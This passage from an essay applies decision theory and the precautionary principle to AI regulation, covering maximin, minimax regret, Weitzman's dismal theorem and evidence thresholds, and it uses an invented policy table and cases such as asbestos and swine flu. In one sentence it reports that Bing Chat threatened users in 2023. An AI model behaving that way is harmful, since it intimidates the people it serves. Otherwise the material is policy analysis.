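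But the choice now depends on the scores in the table, and changing one of them can matter more than the whole disagreement between the forecasters. B's −15 assumes that testing and disclosure avert most of the damage from acceleration. If tests miss most of the dangerous capabilities, a better score might be −35. B would then be the best choice only if the chance of acceleration were between about 21% and 34%, and both groups of forecasters would choose A. Under minimax regret, the choice would switch to C because B's largest regret would be 25.

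This is still an improvement in some respects, because researchers can measure part of what determines B's score, for instance by hiding known dangerous capabilities in models and counting how often testers find them. They have no comparable experiment for $p$. Other cells are harder to score. The score for C in a stall, for example, combines lost income, slower medical research and perhaps some harm that the cap prevented, and no experiment can determine how many points each is worth.

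The rules also differ in what they require of the scores. To use maximin, officials only have to rank the policies' worst results. For expected value and regret, the size of the differences between scores must also be meaningful, so that, for example, a fall from −15 to −40 is five times as bad as a fall from 10 to 5. Officials who can't agree on the size of these differences have a practical reason to prefer maximin, even if the rule has other faults.

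### Looking only at the worst case

Those faults are considerable. C would still win if A and B each scored 1,000 in the three calmer futures, because maximin compares only the policies' worst scores. With the original numbers, choosing C over B gains 5 points if AI accelerates, but loses 16 if it stalls, 14 if it slows and 8 if it continues. C would be a worse choice than B for anyone who thought acceleration unlikely.

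Defenders usually reply by limiting the rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, for example, applies it only when several conditions hold. One is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the case in the table does not meet that condition.

Maximin chooses the policy with the best guaranteed minimum. When a new regulation's effects are poorly understood, that policy may be to do nothing, although people often think of maximin as the cautious rule and expect it to favour strict regulation. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are under the existing policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, but knows of a proposed change only whether each person would prefer it. Those who prefer the change might gain almost nothing, while those who lose might lose everything. The worst possible average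 under the new policy is therefore always below the known average under the old one, and a maximin planner keeps the old policy whatever the vote. A planner who minimises regret adopts the change if the share of people who prefer it exceeds the current average welfare. If that average is 0.6, a vote of 70% is enough.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the possible scores in different futures overlap. If every result in one future is worse than every result in the others, a rule that ignores the bad future also satisfies the axioms. This is the case in the invented table, where the best score under acceleration, −10, is below the worst score in any other future, −8. Someone could accept the axioms, delete the acceleration column and apply maximin to the rest, which would select A. Few officials would want to defend ignoring the worst future, so they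 need some reason beyond the axioms for considering it.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a compromise that gives weight $\alpha$ to a policy's best result and $1-\alpha$ to its worst:

$$H(a)=\alpha\max_s u(a,s)+(1-\alpha)\min_s u(a,s).$$

In the table, B wins for any $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.93. The formula still ignores every result between the best and the worst, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes a result by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz that makes this hard to avoid. They proposed four axioms for choosing in complete ignorance and showed that, under mild further conditions, any rule satisfying them depends only on the best and worst results of each action. The axioms may well be right for complete ignorance, but officials choosing an AI policy are not completely ignorant, and a rough range of probabilities is enough for the middle columns to affect the choice.

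### When a new option changes the ranking

Minimax regret avoids maximin's exclusive focus on the worst result, but adding a policy can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone adds policy D, an international halt to frontier development, which scores −20, −18, −12 and 10. Because D scores 10 if AI would otherwise accelerate, every other policy's regret in that future rises by 20. The largest regrets are now 50 for A, 25 for B, 20 for C and 30 for D. Minimax regret now selects C, although the scores of A, B and C have not changed and nobody is going to choose D.

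Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any policy which is best in at least one future can become the choice if someone adds a suitable option. An opponent of regulation could get A selected by proposing a scheme that scores 40 if AI stalls, zero if it slows or continues, and −50 if it accelerates. The paper also shows that any rule based on regrets has this defect unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

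Supporters of the regret rule can reply that D may not be irrelevant. If an international halt is available and would turn a loss of 10 into a gain of 10, then B's failure to secure that gain is a real shortcoming, and officials learn something by considering D. This reply doesn't help when someone has put D on the list to influence the result. The sensible precaution is to limit the list to policies the government could adopt, run the comparison with and without those whose feasibility is doubtful, and report whether the winning policy changes.

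Some researchers have kept the rule despite the problem. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the problem as well known and develops axioms for a version of minimax regret under which people don't abandon their plans merely because evidence they expected has arrived. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policy. It takes policies that are each optimal under one model of the climate and economy, calculates how much each would lose if a different model were true, and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum loss. Generating the candidates this way makes it harder to add a decoy, although the result still depends on which models the analysts include.

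Maximin expected utility doesn't have this defect, because adding or removing a policy never changes the order of the others, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains. But it lacks another property of expected value, under which anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer a coin toss between B and a third policy to a coin toss between A and that same policy. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) sets out the weaker axiom behind maximin expected utility, which guarantees this only when the third policy has the same result in every future. Otherwise the third policy might do well where A does badly, so a coin toss between the two would be safer than A alone.

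### Tiny chances of vast loss

Expected value uses every column, and its ranking of two policies doesn't depend on which other policies are on the list. But it can break down when one of the possible losses is enormous, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed with his "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Weitzman asks how much an extra unit of consumption in the future is worth today. The poorer people turn out to be, the more they will value it. Write future consumption as $e^{y}$ times the present level. On a standard assumption about risk aversion, the value of the extra unit is proportional to $e^{-\eta y}$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly people dislike risk. With $\eta=2$, someone reduced to a tenth of today's consumption values the extra unit 100 times as much. Its expected value is then proportional to

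$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy,$$

where $f(y)$ is the probability density of $y$.

If $y$ follows a bell curve and its spread is known, this integral is finite, because the probability of a disaster shrinks faster than the value of the extra unit grows. But analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, so they must allow some chance that it is much larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into Student's *t* distribution. The two curves look nearly identical in the middle, but the *t* distribution has "fat tails", which means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. It shrinks only as a power of $y$, while $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially, so the integral is infinite. More data doesn't solve this problem, because any finite number of observations leaves a fat tail.

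Taken literally, the result implies that people today should give up almost anything for a little more future consumption. Weitzman avoids this implication by setting a floor on consumption that depends on $\lambda$, which represents how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. With $\eta=2$, the floor is $1/(1+\lambda)$ of present consumption. A $\lambda$ of 100, roughly in line with estimates of the value of a single human life relative to yearly consumption, puts the floor at about 1% of today's level, and a $\lambda$ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. The theorem shows that the expected value grows without limit as $\lambda$ does. A cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe may therefore depend mostly on a number that nobody can estimate well.

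William Nordhaus, who had built much of the conventional economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) contains the fullest version of the objections.

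One objection to Weitzman's argument is that it places unlimited value on avoiding zero consumption. Society should then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. People accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so the value they place on survival must be finite.

Nordhaus also doubts that the tails are fat enough. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption falling to a very low level $c$ is proportional to $c^k$, and the expected value of an extra unit is infinite only if risk aversion is at least $k+1$. His estimates of $k$ ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, based on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and on a smaller set of consumption disasters. With $k=3$, risk aversion would have to be 4 or more, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally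 show. Weitzman's illustration used 2. The two models aren't strictly comparable, because Weitzman puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme losses far more likely. Nordhaus's data also come from countries that survived, in a world that could still trade with them and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that hits everyone.

His third objection, probably the most useful to officials, is that the theorem does not include policies. It shows that the expected loss may be infinite, but a government needs to know how much of the loss a given policy would remove. If no policy can stop the very worst asteroids, the enormous loss they would cause does not affect which policy is best.

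Suppose the invented table also includes a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 20 million points, which only the strict cap (C) would prevent. The expected values of A and B each fall by 20 points, and C then has the highest expected value at every value of $p$. If the cap wouldn't prevent the catastrophe either, all three policies lose the same 20 points and their ranking doesn't change. If the cap would prevent it but the loss is 10 million points, B is best when the chance of acceleration is 8% and C is best when it is 20%. The forecasters' disagreement now affects which policy is best, because of a loss whose size nobody can measure.

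Weitzman had anticipated part of the reply, arguing that removing the infinity leaves an extremely large number that depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail. For climate change, Nordhaus could at least suggest a physical limit. He used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide should warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Nordhaus also mentions "robotic enslavement" among the other extreme events that deserve attention. But nobody has a record of technologies similar to advanced AI from which to estimate the worst case, so Weitzman's worry has more force for AI than for climate change.

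Officials can at least find out whether they have the problem. Nordhaus describes a planner deciding how far buildings should stand from an earthquake fault. The planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then adds rarer ones in steps, down to a 0.1% chance, a 0.01% chance and beyond. If the recommended distance levels off, the rarest earthquakes don't matter much. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the answer depends on an arbitrary probability cut-off, and quoting a single expected value would be misleading.

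### What counts as good enough

Robust satisficing is meant to work without a forecast and without letting one extreme case decide the choice of policy. Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to it. The rule may implicitly rely on probabilities, and it isn't obvious why we should choose a policy that is merely good enough over the best one.

The suspicion about hidden probabilities comes from the word "range". To say that B passes across a wider range of futures than A, an analyst must measure that range, and counting futures gives each the same weight. If all futures are equally likely, and a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, a policy's expected value equals the share of futures in which it passes. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues acknowledged this about their own measure of robustness in 1972. An analyst who rejects equal weighting because nobody knows the odds may therefore still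 use it when counting futures.

An analyst might avoid this problem by counting probabilities instead of futures, measuring how much of the range of $p$ gives a policy an acceptable expected value. If the minimum acceptable value is zero, B is acceptable for any $p$ up to about 30%, A for any $p$ up to about 16%, and C for none. But if the analyst treats every $p$ from 0 to 100% as equally likely to be correct, the overall probability of acceleration is the average, 50%, so the analyst is using a definite probability again. The statistician Leonard Savage made this objection long ago.

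Mogensen and Thorstad offer the reply that it makes sense to speak of the chance that a particular $p$ is right only if one member of the set is right. Some philosophers hold that the correct response to vague evidence is an equally vague opinion, which the whole set of probabilities represents. On this view, no member of the set is the true one, and measuring part of the set does not give it a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty so often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct value to discover. They also see that the reply can't defend counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

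The analyst doesn't need to count futures when a policy passes in all of them. B's regret is 5 or less in all four futures, so it passes with any weights. But when every policy fails in some future, the analyst has to decide which failures matter less, and that decision relies on hidden probabilities. It would be more honest to state the weights openly.

The obvious precedent for accepting a good enough policy is Herbert Simon's "satisficing", his term for searching through options one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. That saves effort, but officials with a finished table can already see all the options. Supporters also can't point to a record of success, since these decisions play out over decades. And if passing the mark were all that mattered, the rule could permit a policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both passed. Supporters can avoid that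 by requiring a pass and then choosing among the passing policies on other grounds.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better justification in the theory of voting. They treat each probability distribution in the set as a voter. Martin Starr devised a rule in the 1960s that selects the policy that is best under the most distributions, much like an election in which everyone votes for one candidate. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

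Starr's rule can suffer from vote-splitting, as ordinary elections do. In the invented table, B is best for about 67% of the possible values of $p$, C for 28% and A for 5%, so B wins under Starr's rule. Suppose the ministry drafts three slightly different versions of B, each best for a third of the values where B was best. Each version gets about 22%, so C wins, although having more versions of B to choose from is no reason to impose a strict cap. Approval voting avoids this problem here, because each version of B passes for about 30% of the values and C still passes for none.

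This defence works only if the passing mark is fixed. RAND's usual standard, low regret, changes with the list of policies being compared. Adding policy D raises B's regret under acceleration from 5 to 25, so B no longer passes there. Robert Lempert and colleagues preferred regret because decision makers want to avoid looking foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that changing the list doesn't affect whether a policy passes, particularly where catastrophe is possible. If no policy could have kept the planet habitable, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

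They concede that other voting methods might be better still, and some of those need no passing mark. The choice of mark also needs a defence, because it can change the winner. In the table, A passes in the most futures if the mark is 5, and C does if it is −12. At −20, B and C both pass in every future. Officials who use the rule should therefore choose the mark before they see the scores, and explain what kind of loss it stands for.

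## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Decision rules rank policies once someone has scored them, but opponents of a regulation often object before that stage, arguing that the evidence of danger is too weak to justify acting at all. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. He explained that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Few people would disagree with that, but it is harder to decide how much evidence a given measure needs and who should have to produce it.

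### A threshold for acting

Suppose a measure costs $C$ whether or not a danger is real. The danger would cause a loss of $L$, and the measure would prevent a share $e$ of that loss. If the danger has probability $p$, doing nothing has an expected loss of $pL$, while acting has an expected loss of $C+p(1-e)L$. Acting is therefore better when

$$p>\frac{C}{eL}.$$

If a measure costs 1 and prevents half of a loss of 100, the threshold is $1/(0.5\times100)$, or 2%. The earlier calculation on compulsory AI testing was the special case in which the measure prevents the whole loss.

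The threshold for acting depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. If a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, an official who acts on a false alarm wastes 1, while one who ignores a real danger gives up a net saving of 49. A missed danger is therefore 49 times as bad as a false alarm, so a 1-in-50 chance of danger is enough to justify the measure. An official who waits until 95% sure treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That ratio may suit a scientist deciding whether to treat a finding as established, since other scientists will build on it, but it is seldom right for a regulator.

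The formula compares one measure with doing nothing. When officials have several measures to choose from, as they usually do, they should compare the extra cost of a stricter measure with the extra protection it gives. This table uses invented figures and a loss of 100.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold against doing nothing | Threshold against the previous measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
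| Incident reporting | 0.02 | 5% | 0.4% | – |
| Independent testing | 1 | 50% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Ban on release | 20 | 90% | 22% | 48% |

Someone who puts the chance of the danger at 30% and compares the ban only with doing nothing would support the ban, because its expected gain is 7. But testing has an expected gain of 14. The ban becomes the best choice only when the chance of the danger reaches about 50%.

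If nobody can give a probability, officials can still calculate the right-hand side of the formula, because it doesn't contain $p$. They can then ask whether there is any good reason to think the chance is below 2%, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. If advisers' estimates fall on both sides of 2%, ranging from 0.1% to 20% for example, the formula doesn't settle whether to test.

Under minimax regret, officials would choose testing in that case, because the largest regret from testing is 1 and the largest from doing nothing is 49. In general, they would adopt any measure that costs less than half the loss it would prevent, as if the danger had a 50% chance of being real. This rule is far too lax, because anybody can describe a disaster large enough to justify a measure. Officials therefore need some minimum of evidence before they include a danger in the calculation.

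### Three texts of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of principles holding that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that variations on it appear in at least fourteen international documents.

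The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a conference in Brazil. A group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials produced a much more demanding version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The European Commission, the European Union's executive, set out its own approach in *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

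| | Rio | Wingspread | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Dangerous effects that may breach the chosen level of protection |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links not fully established | A scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, that leaves the risk uncertain |
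| Action | States may not cite uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion to the protection sought, and sometimes nothing |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity | On producers where products need prior approval, otherwise case by case |

Principle 15 rules out only one argument for delay, that the science is not fully certain. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much. The principle also sets no minimum level of evidence for acting. Sunstein calls weak versions of the precautionary principle like this one a truism, but a useful one, because people do sometimes demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem.

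The Wingspread group dropped the conditions that damage be serious and measures cost-effective, and it moved the burden of proof. According to SEHN, existing practice gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had harmed them, whereas the principle would make those responsible for an activity vouch for its harmlessness. Sunstein notes that the effect of this shift depends on what they have to show. Nobody can prove that a product will never cause harm, but companies routinely prove that a product has passed specified tests.

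The European Commission wanted to give officials a procedure for applying the precautionary principle and to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism. Officials first identify a potential harm and have scientists evaluate it. They may invoke the principle only if that evaluation can't determine the risk with enough certainty. A minority scientific view can count if the scientists who hold it are credible. Whether to act is then a political decision, and funding research or warning the public may be enough. The Commission also says that measures should be consistent with those in similar fields where the data are complete, and that officials should review them as the science develops.

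The Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. Companies already had to produce evidence before selling medicines, pesticides and food additives. According to *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary, consumers or their associations have to demonstrate the danger in most other cases, though officials can shift the burden to a producer in a particular case.

Sunstein finds this approach generally sensible, except that the Commission gives the protection of health precedence over economic considerations. A tiny improvement in health wouldn't justify enormous spending, which can itself damage health. The procedure can also support very different decisions. An official applying the consistency test to AI would arrive at strict controls by comparing it to medicines and almost none by comparing it to ordinary software.

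The House of Commons committee's bill would regulate AI more like medicines by requiring high-risk systems to undergo a safety assessment first. But drug companies test a product for a named condition, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Parliament or the regulator would therefore have to specify which dangers a developer must address and what result would count as a pass. Otherwise, a rule that "the developer bears the burden" could require anything from a completed form to a proof that no developer could provide.

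### Can a precaution violate the principle?

Sunstein mainly targets a strong version of the precautionary principle, which calls for strict regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that regulation also creates risks, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, as well as everything in between. This objection is more basic than the common one that the principle would be ruinously expensive.

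Some of the risks come from losing a product's benefits. Long testing protects patients from unsafe drugs, but some patients will die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Others come from substitutes. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and manufacturers that give up asbestos may switch to materials that also cause cancer.

American regulation of arsenic in drinking water offers a numerical example of the problem. Officials considered lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives saved ranged from 5 to 112 a year. Sunstein also cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million spent, because it makes people poorer and poorer people die younger. On those figures, spending $200 million a year would cause about 28 or 13 deaths a year. The stricter limit might therefore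 save about a hundred lives a year on balance, or it might cause more deaths than it prevented. Sunstein doesn't endorse the estimates, which are disputed, but they are plausible enough to trigger a principle of acting on speculative evidence.

A strict cap on AI has the same difficulty. It might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay medical research or deprive network defenders of tools that attackers obtain elsewhere. Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they feel losses more strongly than missed gains and look at one hazard at a time.

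The objection is convincing against a principle that requires almost no evidence and gives no way to rank harms. It is weaker against a rule that only shifts the burden of proof. If a company must supply test results before selling a product, everyone knows what to do next, even if the delay has drawbacks. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version on related grounds, arguing that it gives firms a clear message to research the risks of what they sell.

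Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), replies by restricting where the principle applies. He argues that officials should choose the policy with the best worst case (the maximin rule) only if four conditions hold: they lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the other policies could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes under consideration are realistic. The first three conditions come from the philosopher John Rawls, and the fourth excludes invented disasters.

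These conditions remove many of the contradictions Sunstein identified. In the arsenic case, nobody faces an unacceptable collapse, and officials have at least rough estimates, so they can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. If every available policy could realistically end in catastrophe, Gardiner's principle gives no answer, which is better than forbidding everything. For AI, the condition about gains is probably the hardest to meet, because many people hope for large advances in medicine and income. The principle therefore supports a complete halt less strongly than it supports measures that keep most of those gains. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply, argues that Gardiner's conditions do not match people's intuitions even in the central environmental cases, and that precautionary principles do not form a single scale from weak to strong.

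In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel keeps the principle broader but requires proportionality. Each use of the principle must specify a level of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it does not also count against it. It must also be efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of those that pass this test.

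Suppose officials decide that "a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe" is enough evidence to act on, and propose a national halt to frontier AI. If opponents can show an equally plausible route from the halt to catastrophe, perhaps because a hostile state gains a decisive military lead, the proposal fails the consistency test. Compulsory testing passes unless someone can describe a plausible route from testing to catastrophe. Officials could also demand stronger evidence, which might eliminate the argument for the halt, the argument against it, or both. People will still disagree about which routes are plausible, but they have to apply the same standard to the danger and the proposed remedy, which they often fail to do in public arguments about AI.

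### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to get. They quote several people who wanted more evidence first. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

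According to Casper and colleagues, the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and many researchers have worked for or taken money from the companies that regulation would affect.

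A good safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failure on each flight would still complete nine flights about one time in twenty ($0.72^9\approx0.05$). The whole fleet had flown 24 times, and even that record was too short to rule out a 10% failure rate with confidence. The same reasoning applies to several years of AI use without a catastrophe, and each new generation of models also differs from the one that built up the record.

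Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" that smoking was harmful. Casper and colleagues report that five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors, including a vice-president of Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't make the paper's argument wrong. People who demanded more proof of dangers that turned out not to exist used much the same words, but nobody collects their statements, so the tobacco comparison is weak evidence too.

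Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning certain uses. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these improve that understanding.

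They list fifteen such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. Britain had adopted only one, its AI institute.

Some of these measures, such as a legal duty to keep safety records, would also remove companies' incentive not to look for dangers or record them. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because the documents may help an opponent in court, as they did in a well-known American case against Ford.

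The threshold formula suggests that the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric implies. Bommasani's group wants strong evidence for costly, binding policies, while Casper and colleagues would act on weak evidence when the measures are cheap. Both positions follow from dividing a measure's cost by the same loss. They still disagree about how cheap process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring too many companies to register practically negligible, which is plausible. Outside testing costs more, and it becomes a substantive restriction if a developer can't release a model without passing. The British committee's bill includes both process rules and substantive restrictions, and Parliament could reasonably require much stronger evidence for blocking a system than for ordering an assessment.

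### California's answer

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make models misbehave as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

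Bommasani and colleagues also recommend policies that generate more evidence. Developers would publish information about their data, safety practices and testing. Outside researchers who probe models would get legal protection, and whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation. Developers would have to report specified kinds of harm to the government, and users could do so voluntarily. The list of reportable events would start short, because earlier systems in other industries collected so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find.

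The gaps in the evidence are large. In a 2024 index of developers' openness, the average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models after release. The evidence was also changing quickly. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025, and by the final version in June they judged that there was more evidence of models helping novices towards chemical or biological weapons. A government that had based its policy on the March evidence would have needed to revisit it within three months.

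Their historical cases are less conclusive. They cite the Stern Review, a British government study that estimated that inaction on climate change would cost at least 5% of world output a year and possibly 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. They conclude that acting on projections can save money. But economists made those projections using physical models of the climate and decades of data, and some economists, including William Nordhaus, still disputed how the Review valued the distant future. Nobody has a comparable model of what advanced AI would do to the economy.

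Bommasani, Li and eighteen others similarly argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should help to produce evidence as well as draw on it. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the California study, was one of the five researchers whose company ties Casper and colleagues had criticised. But the California recommendations overlap heavily with Casper and colleagues' fifteen measures, so in this case the demand for evidence has not been a way to avoid regulation.

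### Resilience, lost benefits and incumbents

Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, and Sayash Kapoor object to estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe at all. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, argues that such estimates are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, so that it can absorb and recover from harm whatever AI turns out to do. Better defences for computer networks, for instance, help against human hackers as well as AI. They oppose restricting who may build or obtain powerful models, partly because the restrictions become harder to enforce as costs fall, and partly because a world that depends on a few developers suffers more when one of them fails.

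In the formula, resilience reduces $L$. If better defences halve the loss in the earlier table to 50, the threshold for independent testing rises from 2% to 4%, and the threshold for a ban, compared with doing nothing, rises from 22% to 44%. Resilience can therefore make restrictions unnecessary, and officials can justify building it without agreeing on the odds. But it helps only with harms that leave a society able to recover. It also takes time to build, and attackers may strike before it is in place.

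Critics of precaution also worry about the benefits it prevents. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that if people plan only for the worst cases, the best ones will never happen. Officials can account for this in the formula by including lost benefits in $C$, but they often count only the cost of compliance. Patients harmed by a drug can sue its maker and appear on the news, while those who would have benefited from a drug that came too late usually don't know it. The same will be true of people who miss out on discoveries a delayed AI system might have made.

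The last main complaint is that safety rules favour large, established firms. If compliance costs every developer $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million model and doubles the cost of a $5 million one. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of what their fifteen measures would require. That shows those companies could bear the rules, but it doesn't address the burden on new competitors.

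Exempting small firms would help, but Bommasani and colleagues warn against using headcount or similar measures of company size. A small company can build a very capable model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, while a huge retailer experimenting with AI may pose little danger. They prefer thresholds based on what a model can do or how many people it affects, though a developer may then not learn which rules apply until the model is finished. Thresholds based on computing power give earlier notice but are poor guides to danger, so Bommasani and colleagues would use them at most as a first filter.

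### The record of late action and false alarms

If governments have usually acted too late, that is a reason to require less evidence before acting, and if they have usually overreacted, it is a reason to require more. The main collection of cases in which governments acted too late is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the EU's European Environment Agency. It contains fourteen case studies, including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease, and a second volume followed in 2013.

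Asbestos is the clearest example. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm from its dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type until 1999. The Agency cites a Dutch estimate of the losses from delay in the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, when the link to a cancer called mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. Those figures give a rough idea of how much can be lost by waiting for proof, at least with a material that stays in buildings for decades.

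In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner studied the opposite mistake by examining 88 alleged false alarms, collected from critics' writings and interviews with experts. Many involved real risks or risks that scientists were still debating, and in others the government had never regulated at all. The researchers accepted only four as genuine false alarms: the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight (a maize disease), and the American swine flu programme of 1976.

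The swine flu case began in early 1976, when a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination started in October and reached more than 40 million people. The virus never spread beyond the base. Doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among recently vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Investigators later counted 532 such cases and estimated that the vaccine caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. Counts of the deaths range from about 25 to 32.

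The programme was a false alarm, but it is less clear that it was a bad decision. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed it for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), found that the experts had never put a probability on a pandemic in their formal advice. Their private guesses ran from roughly 2% to 20%. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, vaccination would have prevented half those deaths, and each $1 million of spending counts as much as one life. The $135 million spent then counts as 135 deaths, and the vaccine itself caused about 30 more. On these assumptions, the programme was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above 165/25,000, or about 0.7%, which is lower than even the most sceptical expert's guess.

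But the programme had reached only about a fifth of Americans by December. If it would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold rises to 3.3%, and some of the experts' guesses fall below it. The calculation also compares vaccination with doing nothing, although officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak.

### What the case collections leave out

Neither collection can show how often warnings are right. Suppose scientists raise 100 warnings, 20 of them correct, and governments act promptly on half the correct ones and half the mistaken ones. Governments then ignore 50 warnings, of which 10 are correct and 40 are mistaken. A book about delay would take its case studies from the 10 correct ones, so every ignored warning in it would be right. It would leave out the other 40 because people don't write case studies of harmless substances that went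 unregulated.

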